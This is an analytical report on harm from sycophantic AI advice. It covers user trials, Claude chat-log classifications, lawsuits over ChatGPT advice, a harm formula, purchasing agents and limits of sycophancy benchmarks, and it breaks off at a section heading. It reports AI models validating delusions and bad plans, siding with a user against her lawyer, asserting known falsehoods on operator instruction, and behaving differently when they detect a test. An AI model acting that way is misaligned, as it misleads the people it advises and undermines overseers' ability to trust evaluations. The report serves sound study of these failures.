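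The clearest causal evidence concerns personal information, because the researchers randomly assigned which chatbots received it. When GPT-4o had a participant's background details and questionnaire answers, reported uptake was 77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may remember dozens of conversations. Instructing chatbots to emphasise safety or give concrete steps made no reliable difference to uptake.

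### Serious problems and high stakes

People reported following advice even when a lot depended on it. An AI grader rated the stakes of the main recommendation in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. When the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of participants said they had followed the advice, and this share did not reliably fall as the stakes rose. Participants with the most severe problems were the least likely to report following the advice, but 62% of them still said they had. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

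That conclusion may be too strong. The grader rated only the most prominent piece of advice, while participants reported on the advice in general. If GPT-4o told someone to leave their job and update their CV, they could have updated the CV, stayed in the job and still reported following the advice. People also have more reason to act when a problem is serious, so they aren't necessarily being careless if they follow advice just as often when the stakes are higher. Most of the conversations were about fairly low-stakes matters, so there is less evidence about the decisions that could do the most damage.

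The trial also provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because participants saw only replies that had passed a safety filter. A separate model checked every reply, and the system replaced any it flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these.

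Most of the advice participants saw was probably sound. People might have followed harmful replies less often if they had noticed something was wrong, but the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that they would reliably notice.

Following the advice brought no more lasting gain in well-being than a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who reported following the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely to follow advice.

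The researchers found no evidence that the averages hid a subgroup harmed by the personal advice. About 6–8% of participants in each group developed markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Because everyone had some kind of chat, the trial can't show whether either kind was better or worse than none.

### Whether sycophancy made people follow the advice

Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between sycophancy and following advice. Their AI grader scored each of GPT-4o's messages from 0 to 3 on five behaviours: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, putting the user's preferences before accuracy, and seeking the user's approval. The combined score did not reliably predict who later reported following the advice. (The printed estimate lies outside its own uncertainty range, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

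When the researchers examined the five behaviours separately, flattery and approval-seeking were associated with higher uptake, but excessive agreement, the behaviour closest to endorsing a bad plan, was not. These results are exploratory because the researchers looked for them after the main analysis, and checking five behaviours makes a chance finding more likely. The researchers also did not vary the flattery at random, so enthusiastic participants may have drawn more praise and been more likely to act anyway.

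The lack of an overall link is only weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. All participants used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which may have been similarly agreeable with most of them, and that would make any effect hard to detect. That version also predates the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

Asking people whether they followed an AI's advice is also a poor way to measure how often they act on sycophantic replies. If a chatbot only praises a saver's plan to buy shares, it has given encouragement but hardly any advice. The saver could buy the shares and still tell a researcher that they didn't follow the AI's advice. A study would instead have to record what each person planned before the chat and later ask whether they did it.

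### Acts that appear in chat logs

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to classify them. Nobody had asked the users to seek advice or report back. The classifier flagged about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare.

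The rate varied widely by subject. When the researchers counted moderate as well as severe cases, and included conversations in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI, it was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of them had then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values. These included the users mentioned earlier who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, for example to former partners or relatives.

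These percentages can't be compared with the 75.6% in the British trial because they are shares of all conversations, including the many in which the user didn't want advice. They also count only harmful outcomes the user revealed in the same conversation.

Chat logs don't record most of what happens afterwards. The saver might ask about the shares, buy them the next day and never mention them again. Even if the saver opened a new conversation a month later to ask how to recover from the loss, the researchers wouldn't have connected the two, because they analysed each conversation separately. Someone who never discovers that a belief is false also has no reason to express regret. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures a likely lower bound.

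Other errors could make the figures too high. The classifier sometimes misjudged conversations, and a user who writes that they sent a message may not have sent it. Some users would have ended the relationship or sent an angry message even without Claude. So although the figures may undercount the harmful acts that followed a conversation, they are not a lower bound on the acts that Claude caused.

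In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted what they had done.

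A company that relied on such ratings would learn about some of the harm that users had noticed, but would mistake the rest for satisfaction. It would also miss harm that came after the rating. The saver, for instance, would probably rate the chatbot's endorsement on the day they received it, long before the share price fell. However, people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked.

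### Three people who acted

Individual cases can show how someone came to act on an AI's answer, but they aren't a reliable measure of how often this happens, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases and people tend to sue over serious harm.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, he bought sodium bromide online, took it for three months and arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He left hospital after three weeks.

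Doctors diagnosed the poisoning, but only the man's own account links it to ChatGPT. His doctors had no access to the conversation and wrote, in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that they would never know with certainty what the chatbot had told him. According to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*, he said he had read that chloride could be "swapped with bromide, though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Either he ignored that warning or ChatGPT left it out, which would have made its answer dangerously incomplete.

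Nothing suggests that he already had bromide in mind when he asked, so this looks more like a commission error after a wrong or careless answer than false confirmation. ChatGPT may still have gone along with his underlying mistaken belief that he should eliminate chloride.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that this made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The advice would also have been sycophantic if he had told ChatGPT that he hoped to avoid seeing a doctor and it had supported him for that reason.

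The third case comes from a complaint that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in March 2026. It concerns a woman who had settled a disability claim two years earlier and given up the right to pursue it further. A year after the settlement, she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that this was impossible. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement), and that ChatGPT concluded he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says ChatGPT drafted the motion.

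The court refused the motion in February 2025, ruling that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon Life counts 21 further motions in that case and 44 motions and similar documents in a second lawsuit. It also says one of her filings cited a court decision that doesn't exist.

The court's refusal and the filings are on record, but nobody has yet proved in court what ChatGPT said, how much it wrote or whether it changed what she did. Nippon Life also has a financial interest in its version of events. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, and that OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. OpenAI has asked the judge to end the case, arguing that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent the claims require. The case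 was still pending in October 2026 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT sided with the woman against a lawyer who was right that she couldn't reopen the case. By Nippon Life's own account, she had already told the lawyer she wanted to reopen it, so ChatGPT did not give her the idea. But its agreement may have led her to lose the adviser best placed to stop her.

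ChatGPT's drafting may have mattered as much as its agreement. Having to write dozens of legal documents without a lawyer would normally discourage many people from pursuing a hopeless case. Similarly, the Claude users who regretted their messages only had to send what Claude had already written.

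## How harm grows with users, errors, uptake and stakes

The total harm from agreeable advice depends on how many people ask, how often their plans are wrong, how often the AI agrees with the wrong plans, how much its answers change what people do, and how much damage each wrong act does. Multiplying these factors gives an estimate of how much more harm these people suffer than they would without the AI. The example below uses invented numbers.

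### One factor at a time

Suppose users consult an AI N = 1,000,000 times about plans they could carry out. If the plan is wrong in a share w = 0.3 of these consultations, there are 300,000 wrong plans. If a share b = 0.5 of the users with wrong plans would act on them without any advice, there would be 150,000 wrong acts without the AI.

The AI agrees with a share a of the wrong plans and challenges the rest. If a is 0.6, it agrees with 180,000 and challenges 120,000. Suppose 75% of users act after agreement (c = 0.75) and 25% act after a challenge (d = 0.25). Of the 180,000 users the AI agrees with, 135,000 act, which is 45,000 more than would have acted without it. Of the 120,000 it challenges, 30,000 act, which is 30,000 fewer. The AI therefore adds 15,000 wrong acts.

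The last factor is h, the average harm per wrong act, counting acts that happen to do no damage as zero. If 40% of wrong acts lead to a loss and the average loss is £5,000, then h is £2,000 and the extra harm is £30 million. In full:

Extra harm = N × w × [a(c − b) − (1 − a)(b − d)] × h.

The part in square brackets simplifies to ac + (1 − a)d − b. This is the share of people with wrong plans who act after consulting the AI, minus the share who act without it. An experimenter can therefore estimate it by comparing a group that uses the AI with a group that gets no advice, without recording what the AI told each person. Knowing a, c and d separately helps a developer decide whether to change how often the AI agrees or how it words its objections.

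### When the AI prevents harm

The extra harm is zero when a = (b − d)/(c − d). In the example, that happens when the AI agrees with half of the wrong plans. Below that rate, it prevents more wrong acts than it causes. The extra harm is a small difference between large numbers, so modest changes in how people respond can change its sign.

| Change to the example | Extra wrong acts | Agreement rate at which harm begins |
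|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 50% |
| The AI agrees with 40% of wrong plans | −15,000 | 50% |
| Users discount agreement (c = 0.6) | −12,000 | 71% |
| Users resist challenges (d = 0.4) | 33,000 | 29% |
| More users would act anyway (b = 0.6) | −15,000 | 70% |

An AI that agrees with most wrong plans can still do good if its users discount praise and listen to objections. If users ignore objections, even an AI that agrees with far fewer wrong plans can do harm.

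The formula uses one value of b, the share of users who would have acted anyway, for everyone. But enthusiastic users may be more likely both to receive agreement and to act without it. Suppose 60% of those who hear agreement would have acted anyway, compared with 35% of those who hear a challenge. Agreement then adds 27,000 wrong acts instead of 45,000, and challenges prevent 12,000 instead of 30,000. The net increase is still 15,000, but a researcher who assumed the same b for both groups would overestimate the effect of each kind of answer.

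### Good plans encouraged and discouraged

The formula leaves out the 700,000 good plans. Suppose the AI agrees with 90% of them, and users respond to agreement and challenges as before. Agreement leads 157,500 more people to carry out a good plan, and mistaken challenges stop 17,500 others. That is a net gain of 140,000 good acts. If the average good act is worth g, the AI's overall effect is

140,000g − 15,000h.

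This is positive unless the average wrong act costs more than about 9.3 times what the average good act gains.

A stricter AI might agree with fewer plans than the first AI, say 30% of wrong ones and 80% of good ones. It would prevent 45,000 wrong acts but also 35,000 good ones. The change is worthwhile if the average harm from a wrong act is more than 0.78 times the average benefit of a good one. Someone investing a house deposit would want the stricter AI, because a loss could be much larger than any likely gain. A writer trying out plots might prefer the more agreeable one, because a good idea could become a book and a bad one would waste only an afternoon.

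### Which factors researchers have measured

No study has measured all the factors for the same group of chatbot users. The closest measurements come from different people doing different things.

| Factor | Closest measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N, consultations | ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI | Counts users, not consultations about plans |
| w, wrong plans | Clinicians' first diagnoses were wrong in 34% of cases in the melanoma experiment | Not about personal plans |
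| a, agreement with wrong plans | Models cleared 51% of the writers whom Reddit readers had blamed (Cheng and colleagues) | One kind of conflict, with a forced choice of verdict |
| b, acting without advice | Choices of people who had no chat (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Experimental tasks with small stakes |
| c, acting after agreement | 75.6% said they had followed advice about a problem (Luettgau and colleagues) | Self-reports about advice in general, not about endorsed plans |
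| d, acting after a challenge | Clinicians kept 45% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI contradicted | Not about personal plans |
| h, harm per wrong act | Individual medical and legal cases | Mostly severe cases, so no basis for an average |

For ordinary chatbot use, w and h are guesses, and b is little better than a guess. The melanoma experiment shows how much b matters. The AI agreed with 29% of the clinicians' wrong diagnoses. The clinicians kept 87% of the wrong diagnoses it agreed with and 45% of those it contradicted, or 57% overall. If they would have kept 80% on a second look without the AI, it prevented many errors, and it would have reduced errors as long as it agreed with less than about 83% of their wrong diagnoses. If they would have kept only 50% without it, the AI did harm by raising that share to 57%.

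### How many people ask

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. In December it told journalists that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. The number of people may be lower, because OpenAI has acknowledged that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Conlon and Schwardmann add that several competing services report hundreds of millions of users, many of whom probably use ChatGPT too.

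N can also grow faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users consult ChatGPT more often over time and for a wider variety of work. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes people coming to ChatGPT "to decide what to do next", including what to buy, but it is making the company's case for commerce and advertising and doesn't count decisions.

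If 1% of 1.2 billion weekly users each asked about one plan a week, N would be 12 million. With the other numbers from the example, the AI would cause 180,000 extra wrong acts a week. If it agreed with 40% of wrong plans instead of 60%, it would prevent the same number. The number of users affects the size of the effect but doesn't determine whether it is good or bad.

### Whether a large user base multiplies the benefits too

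Defenders of chatbots can object that a billion users multiply the benefits as well as the harm. There is some evidence of benefits, since ordinary, somewhat sycophantic AI made people more accurate in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The objection holds within the formula, where N multiplies the gains from good plans and the losses from wrong ones equally, so more users can't turn a net benefit into a net harm.

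But a developer also has to compare the present AI with a less sycophantic one. Cutting a by one percentage point prevents N × w × 0.01 × (c − d) wrong acts, or 1,500 per million consultations in the example. At 12 million consultations a week, that is 18,000 fewer wrong acts each week. The developer's cost of finding and testing a fix doesn't grow in the same way, so the case for a fix gets stronger as N rises, provided it doesn't discourage too many good plans. This is true even if the AI already does much more good than harm.

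The total also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The gains of thousands of people who fill in their tax forms correctly do not repay a saver who loses a house deposit.

### The two probabilities in medical risk analysis

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, because a faulty device doesn't injure every patient who uses it. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing such risks, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard (ISO, 2019). Harm is the injury or damage itself. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

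*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) applies this to software that learns from data. A missed cancer is a hazardous situation but not yet a harm, because another test may find the cancer or it may develop slowly. The probability of harm is p₁ × p₂, where p₁ is the chance of the wrong output and p₂ is the chance that harm follows from it.

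For the million users in the example, the hazardous situation is the AI agreeing with a wrong plan, so p₁ is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Three-quarters of those users act on the plan, and 40% of those who act lose money, so p₂ is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives 5.4%, or 54,000 people who lose money after the AI agrees with them.

That figure overstates the AI's effect, because 36,000 of those people would have lost money without it, so agreement causes 18,000 extra losses. Challenges prevent 12,000 losses, leaving a net increase of 6,000. A developer who used only p₁ and p₂ would miss both corrections, because neither probability is measured against people who had no AI.

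Some specialists doubt that the two probabilities are usable in practice. Dan O'Leary calls the idea "pedagogical and not practical" and notes that it appears in an annex that creates no requirements. In reply, *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills, 2023) advises using risk tools within their limitations. The same caution applies to the harm formula, which, with the present evidence, is more useful for deciding what to measure than for calculating total harm.

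This framework also lacks official guidance for chatbots. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published advice on applying the standard to machine learning, but excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI.

### Repeated questions and shared errors

Haimerl and Reich explain that risk analysts usually treat separate risks as independent and add them up. On that assumption, twice as many consultations mean twice as much harm. The assumption fails when someone asks about the same plan several times. A saver with one deposit can lose it only once, so counting ten conversations about it as ten plans would exaggerate the harm.

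Asking repeatedly can also make users more likely to act on a wrong plan. Suppose users ask up to three times, stop at the first agreement, and otherwise respond as before. If the AI agrees with wrong plans 60% of the time and its answers are independent, 93.6% of users with wrong plans hear agreement. The extra wrong acts then rise from 15,000 to 65,400 for the same million plans. The true increase would probably be smaller, because real answers aren't fully independent and some users would remember the earlier objections.

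There is evidence that some people do seek agreement repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues found that, in Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, users most often sought out the distortion and built on it. Most of the patterns they identified worsened as the conversation went on. In one, users kept asking questions like "am I crazy?" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges and treated each confirmation as proof. This fits the simulations of growing false certainty described earlier, but the study didn't compare what users did after one confirmation with what they did after many.

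Harm can also grow faster than the number of users when many of them make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 savers each hold £20,000 of shares in the same small company, and they push the price down by 5% when they all sell together. They lose £1,000 each, or £1 million in total. If 2,000 savers push the price down by 10%, they lose £2,000 each, or £4 million in total. Doubling the number of sellers quadruples their total loss, although some of that loss is a gain for whoever buys the shares cheaply.

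Sycophancy doesn't always make errors more alike. A sycophantic AI tells optimists to buy and pessimists to sell, so their trades partly cancel out, whereas an AI with one mistaken view of its own sends them all in the same direction. Sycophancy endangers the market when most users already share an enthusiasm. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that AI draws decisions together is also less reassuring here, because people whose decisions have moved closer together are more likely to fail together if the AI is wrong.

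The financial simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues offers indirect evidence that AI advice could lead many people to sell shares at the same time. The AI recommended holding slightly less in shares when questions mentioned inflation or a recession, and many people would mention a recession in the same frightening week. But the simulated investors' trades had no effect on prices, so the simulation can't show whether such selling would move a market.

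### Acts that can't be undone

The harm from a reversible mistake depends on how long the person takes to notice it. Someone whose savings account costs them £50 a month loses £100 if they switch after two months and £600 if they switch after a year. If they ask a sycophantic AI whether the account was a good choice, the answer may be yes, which can delay the switch. The AI then increases h as well as the number of wrong acts.

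When someone can't undo an act, noticing the mistake comes too late. Sharma and colleagues report that some of the Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had already sent the messages, and an apology can repair only some of the damage.

This is a reason for an AI to be more willing to challenge irreversible plans. A saver who is wrongly talked out of buying shares can usually buy them next month, but someone who is wrongly encouraged to resign may not get their job back. But delay isn't always the safer mistake, as shown by the earlier case of the pastor who says he put off medical treatment. The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues can't show how people respond to reversibility on its own, because reversibility was only one part of the stakes rating.

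### Rare outcomes that dominate the total

Suppose 99% of the 15,000 extra wrong acts cost £100 each and the other 1% cost £100,000 each. The 14,850 small losses add up to about £1.5 million and the 150 large ones to £15 million, so 1% of the acts cause about 91% of the harm.

A researcher who followed 100 people who had acted wrongly would have a 37% chance of seeing no large loss. In that case, the researcher would estimate h at £100, when its true value is about £1,100.

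Haimerl and Reich make a related point about risk matrices, tables that sort risks by probability and severity. If each step up either scale represents a factor of ten, the risks with the highest combined level make up most of the total risk. An outcome one-hundredth as common but a thousand times as severe contributes ten times as much harm. On an example scale they reproduce, a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 counts as "probable", the second-highest of five levels. Claude users appeared to have acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, a rate that would fall in that range.

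At that rate, even 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain only about two such cases. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about that many chats, but on set tasks with small stakes, so their experiment could measure average choices but couldn't reveal much about rare disasters. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Most of those may do no lasting damage, and their method couldn't estimate how much damage the others do.

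Multiplying averages also underestimates the harm if the people most affected by agreement have the most to lose. Suppose agreement makes half of users 10 percentage points more likely to act, with an average harm of £1,000 per act, and makes the other half 40 points more likely to act, with an average harm of £9,000. Multiplying the averages, 25 points and £5,000, gives an extra harm of £1,250 per user, but the true figure is £1,850.

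Some evidence suggests that risks cluster in this way. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for harm, and that potential was more likely to have led to actual harm. The same was true of users who were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. These are correlations, and a person in crisis may make worse decisions with or without an AI.

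### Agents that carry out the plan

An AI agent can carry out a plan as well as comment on it, which removes some of the delay and effort that give people time to reconsider. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that its personal agents, called dots, were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves.

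Users still have to approve purchases by reviewing the items and the total, choosing a card, and confirming with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time. Approval protects users against an agent that buys the wrong thing, but it is less useful against a bad plan. For example, if an agent could place the saver's share order, a screen showing the company and the price would include nothing about the house.

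Harm can increase greatly when an agent completes every plan that users decide on. Suppose that, in the example, 90% of users decide to go ahead after the AI agrees and 30% after it challenges them, and that five-sixths of those who decide to go ahead then act. This gives the original values of c (0.75) and d (0.25). If an agent completes all of these plans, c rises to 0.9 and d to 0.3. The extra wrong acts then increase from 15,000 to 48,000, although the AI agrees no more often than before.

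Sharma and colleagues describe Claude conversations that fall between advice and action. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, users asked for complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them. They seemed to accept the text with little or no change, and they skipped the writing, which is when many people decide not to send a message.

Device makers have recognised the problem with automatic action. ISO's final draft guidance on machine learning (2026) describes devices that generate treatment options, choose one and carry it out with little or no direct user action, and concludes that human oversight is critical.

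Agents could also prevent some harm. One with access to the saver's emails might find the mortgage application and ask about the two-year deadline, while a chatbot would have this information only if the saver mentioned it. But agents are still unreliable. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026) describes ShellBench, a test based on more than 10 million real interactions, in which the most advanced models failed at everyday tasks more than a third of the time. A failure may stop a bad plan by accident, but it may also add a new mistake, such as placing an order twice.

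A developer could restore the pause by making the agent wait a day before any large act the user can't reverse. If one in six users changed their minds in that time, the extra wrong acts in the example would fall from 48,000 back to 15,000. The delay would also stop some good plans, so it makes most sense where a mistake would do far more harm than a day's delay.

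## What tests of answer content show and what they miss

Developers can test the content of a model's answers without involving any users. These tests estimate how often the model agrees with people who are wrong, which is one factor in the harm formula.

### Three common tests

In a wrong-belief test, the tester states something false and checks whether the model goes along with it. One example of sycophancy from Bo and colleagues is a model agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 just because the user's message says so. The tester should also ask the question neutrally, to separate sycophancy from other errors. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly when asked neutrally, and 35 when the user states a wrong belief, the difference of 25 percentage points is a measure of its sycophancy.

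In a pushback test, the tester objects to a correct answer. For example, the tester asks which planet is closest to the Sun, the model answers Mercury, and the tester replies that this seems wrong and asks if the model is sure. The score is the share of correct answers the model abandons. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those answers, the score is 25%.

A verdict test compares the model's judgement with people's. For example, Cheng and colleagues used the forum post about rubbish left on a tree branch. Readers had blamed the writer, so a model that cleared the writer sided with a user who was in the wrong. The score is the share of such posts in which the model clears the writer, and it is only as reliable as the readers' verdicts.

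If the user is wrong in every item of these tests, a useless model that rejected every belief, never changed an answer and blamed every writer would get a perfect score. A balanced test also needs items in which the user's belief is correct, the model's first answer is wrong and should change when challenged, or the writer did nothing wrong.

Bo and colleagues point out that most sycophancy tests also stop after one question and answer. A chatbot that objects to the saver's plan in its first reply may give in after the saver has defended the plan for half an hour, and a single-question test would record only the objection.

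### What developers publish

Developers report many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Publishing both is useful because a model can become less sycophantic by discouraging everyone. But the saver can't tell from an improvement over an older model how often Sonnet 5 still endorses a bad plan.

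Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. Its summary describes behaviour related to sycophancy but doesn't mention sycophancy itself. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the claim fairly harmless. System prompts usually come from the business that deploys a model, so this is a different fault from agreeing with the user.

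No heading in the safety, health, hallucinations and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names sycophancy. The chapters do include tests of deception and mental health conversations with simulated users, and either could reveal some sycophantic behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, covers similar subjects and lists a separate mental health benchmark. Headings are weak evidence of what a company tests, because a result can appear under another name and companies don't publish everything.

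Published scores may also be a poor guide to ordinary use if models can tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so these figures don't show whether the model is less sycophantic in tests than elsewhere.

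### Why a better score may not mean less harm

The argument that these tests are insufficient has four premises. People can act differently on the same answer. Harm depends on stakes that the grader doesn't see. Users influence the answers they get, so a tester's questions may not produce the same ones. And a developer that relies on users' approval may reward sycophancy instead of correcting it.

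There is good evidence that people respond differently to the same kind of answer. In the skin experiment described earlier, wrong AI explanations misled laypeople but not physicians. A test score alone is therefore not enough to calculate harm, but it is still useful. If people act more often after agreement than after a challenge, and nothing else changes, a model that agrees with fewer wrong plans will do less harm.

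However, other things may change too, such as how users respond to challenges. In the earlier example, the AI agreed with 60% of 300,000 wrong plans. Users acted on 75% of the plans it agreed with and 25% of those it challenged, which made 165,000 wrong acts. Suppose the developer cuts agreement to 40%, but the new challenges are so preachy that users ignore them and act on 50% of the challenged plans, just as they would have without the AI. The AI now agrees with 120,000 wrong plans and challenges 180,000, and users carry out 90,000 from each group. The test score has improved by 20 points, but wrong acts have risen to 180,000.

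The stakes also differ between users, since one saver may invest £200 and another £20,000 after identical answers. Testers could address part of this problem by asking the same question with each amount and checking whether the model becomes more cautious, or by leaving the amount out and checking whether the model asks for it. They would still be grading answers to imagined savers, and wouldn't know how many real users have £20,000 at risk.

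### When users ask the questions themselves

The best evidence that users shape the answers comes from a medical trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about a patient with symptoms. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

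The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which another model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People in the control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

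People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. Participants left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants weren't much better at picking out the right ones. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, which gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one than a model that lists several.

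Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people sent similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. A test that used only one wording could have recorded either a success or a dangerous failure.

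Medical exam questions did not predict these problems. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. The simulated patients weren't a good substitute for people either. When the task was choosing what to do, each ten-point increase in the simulated score went with an increase of only two to three points in the human score, with wide margins of error. When the task was naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores.

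This study looked at interaction in general and didn't measure whether the models agreed with participants' mistaken ideas, although some participants invited agreement with questions like "Could this be related to stress?" Scores on the exam questions didn't predict how people performed, which shows that a good score in one setting may not carry over to another. But those questions tested medical knowledge, so the result doesn't show that sycophancy tests would fail too.

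Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. The participants were also reading about someone else's illness. People with symptoms of their own might describe them more fully, or they might panic and leave more out.

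### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how approval can hide a fault. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

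The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

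This is good evidence against relying on user approval, and it fits the finding that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with potential for harm. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so this isn't evidence that such tests fail. A wrong-belief test might have caught the problem, since the faults OpenAI describes were visible in the text. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what users did as a result, so the harm from those few days is unknown.

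OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings look good. The lack of a sycophancy heading in its later system cards doesn't show that it broke that promise.

### Manipulative text and what people did

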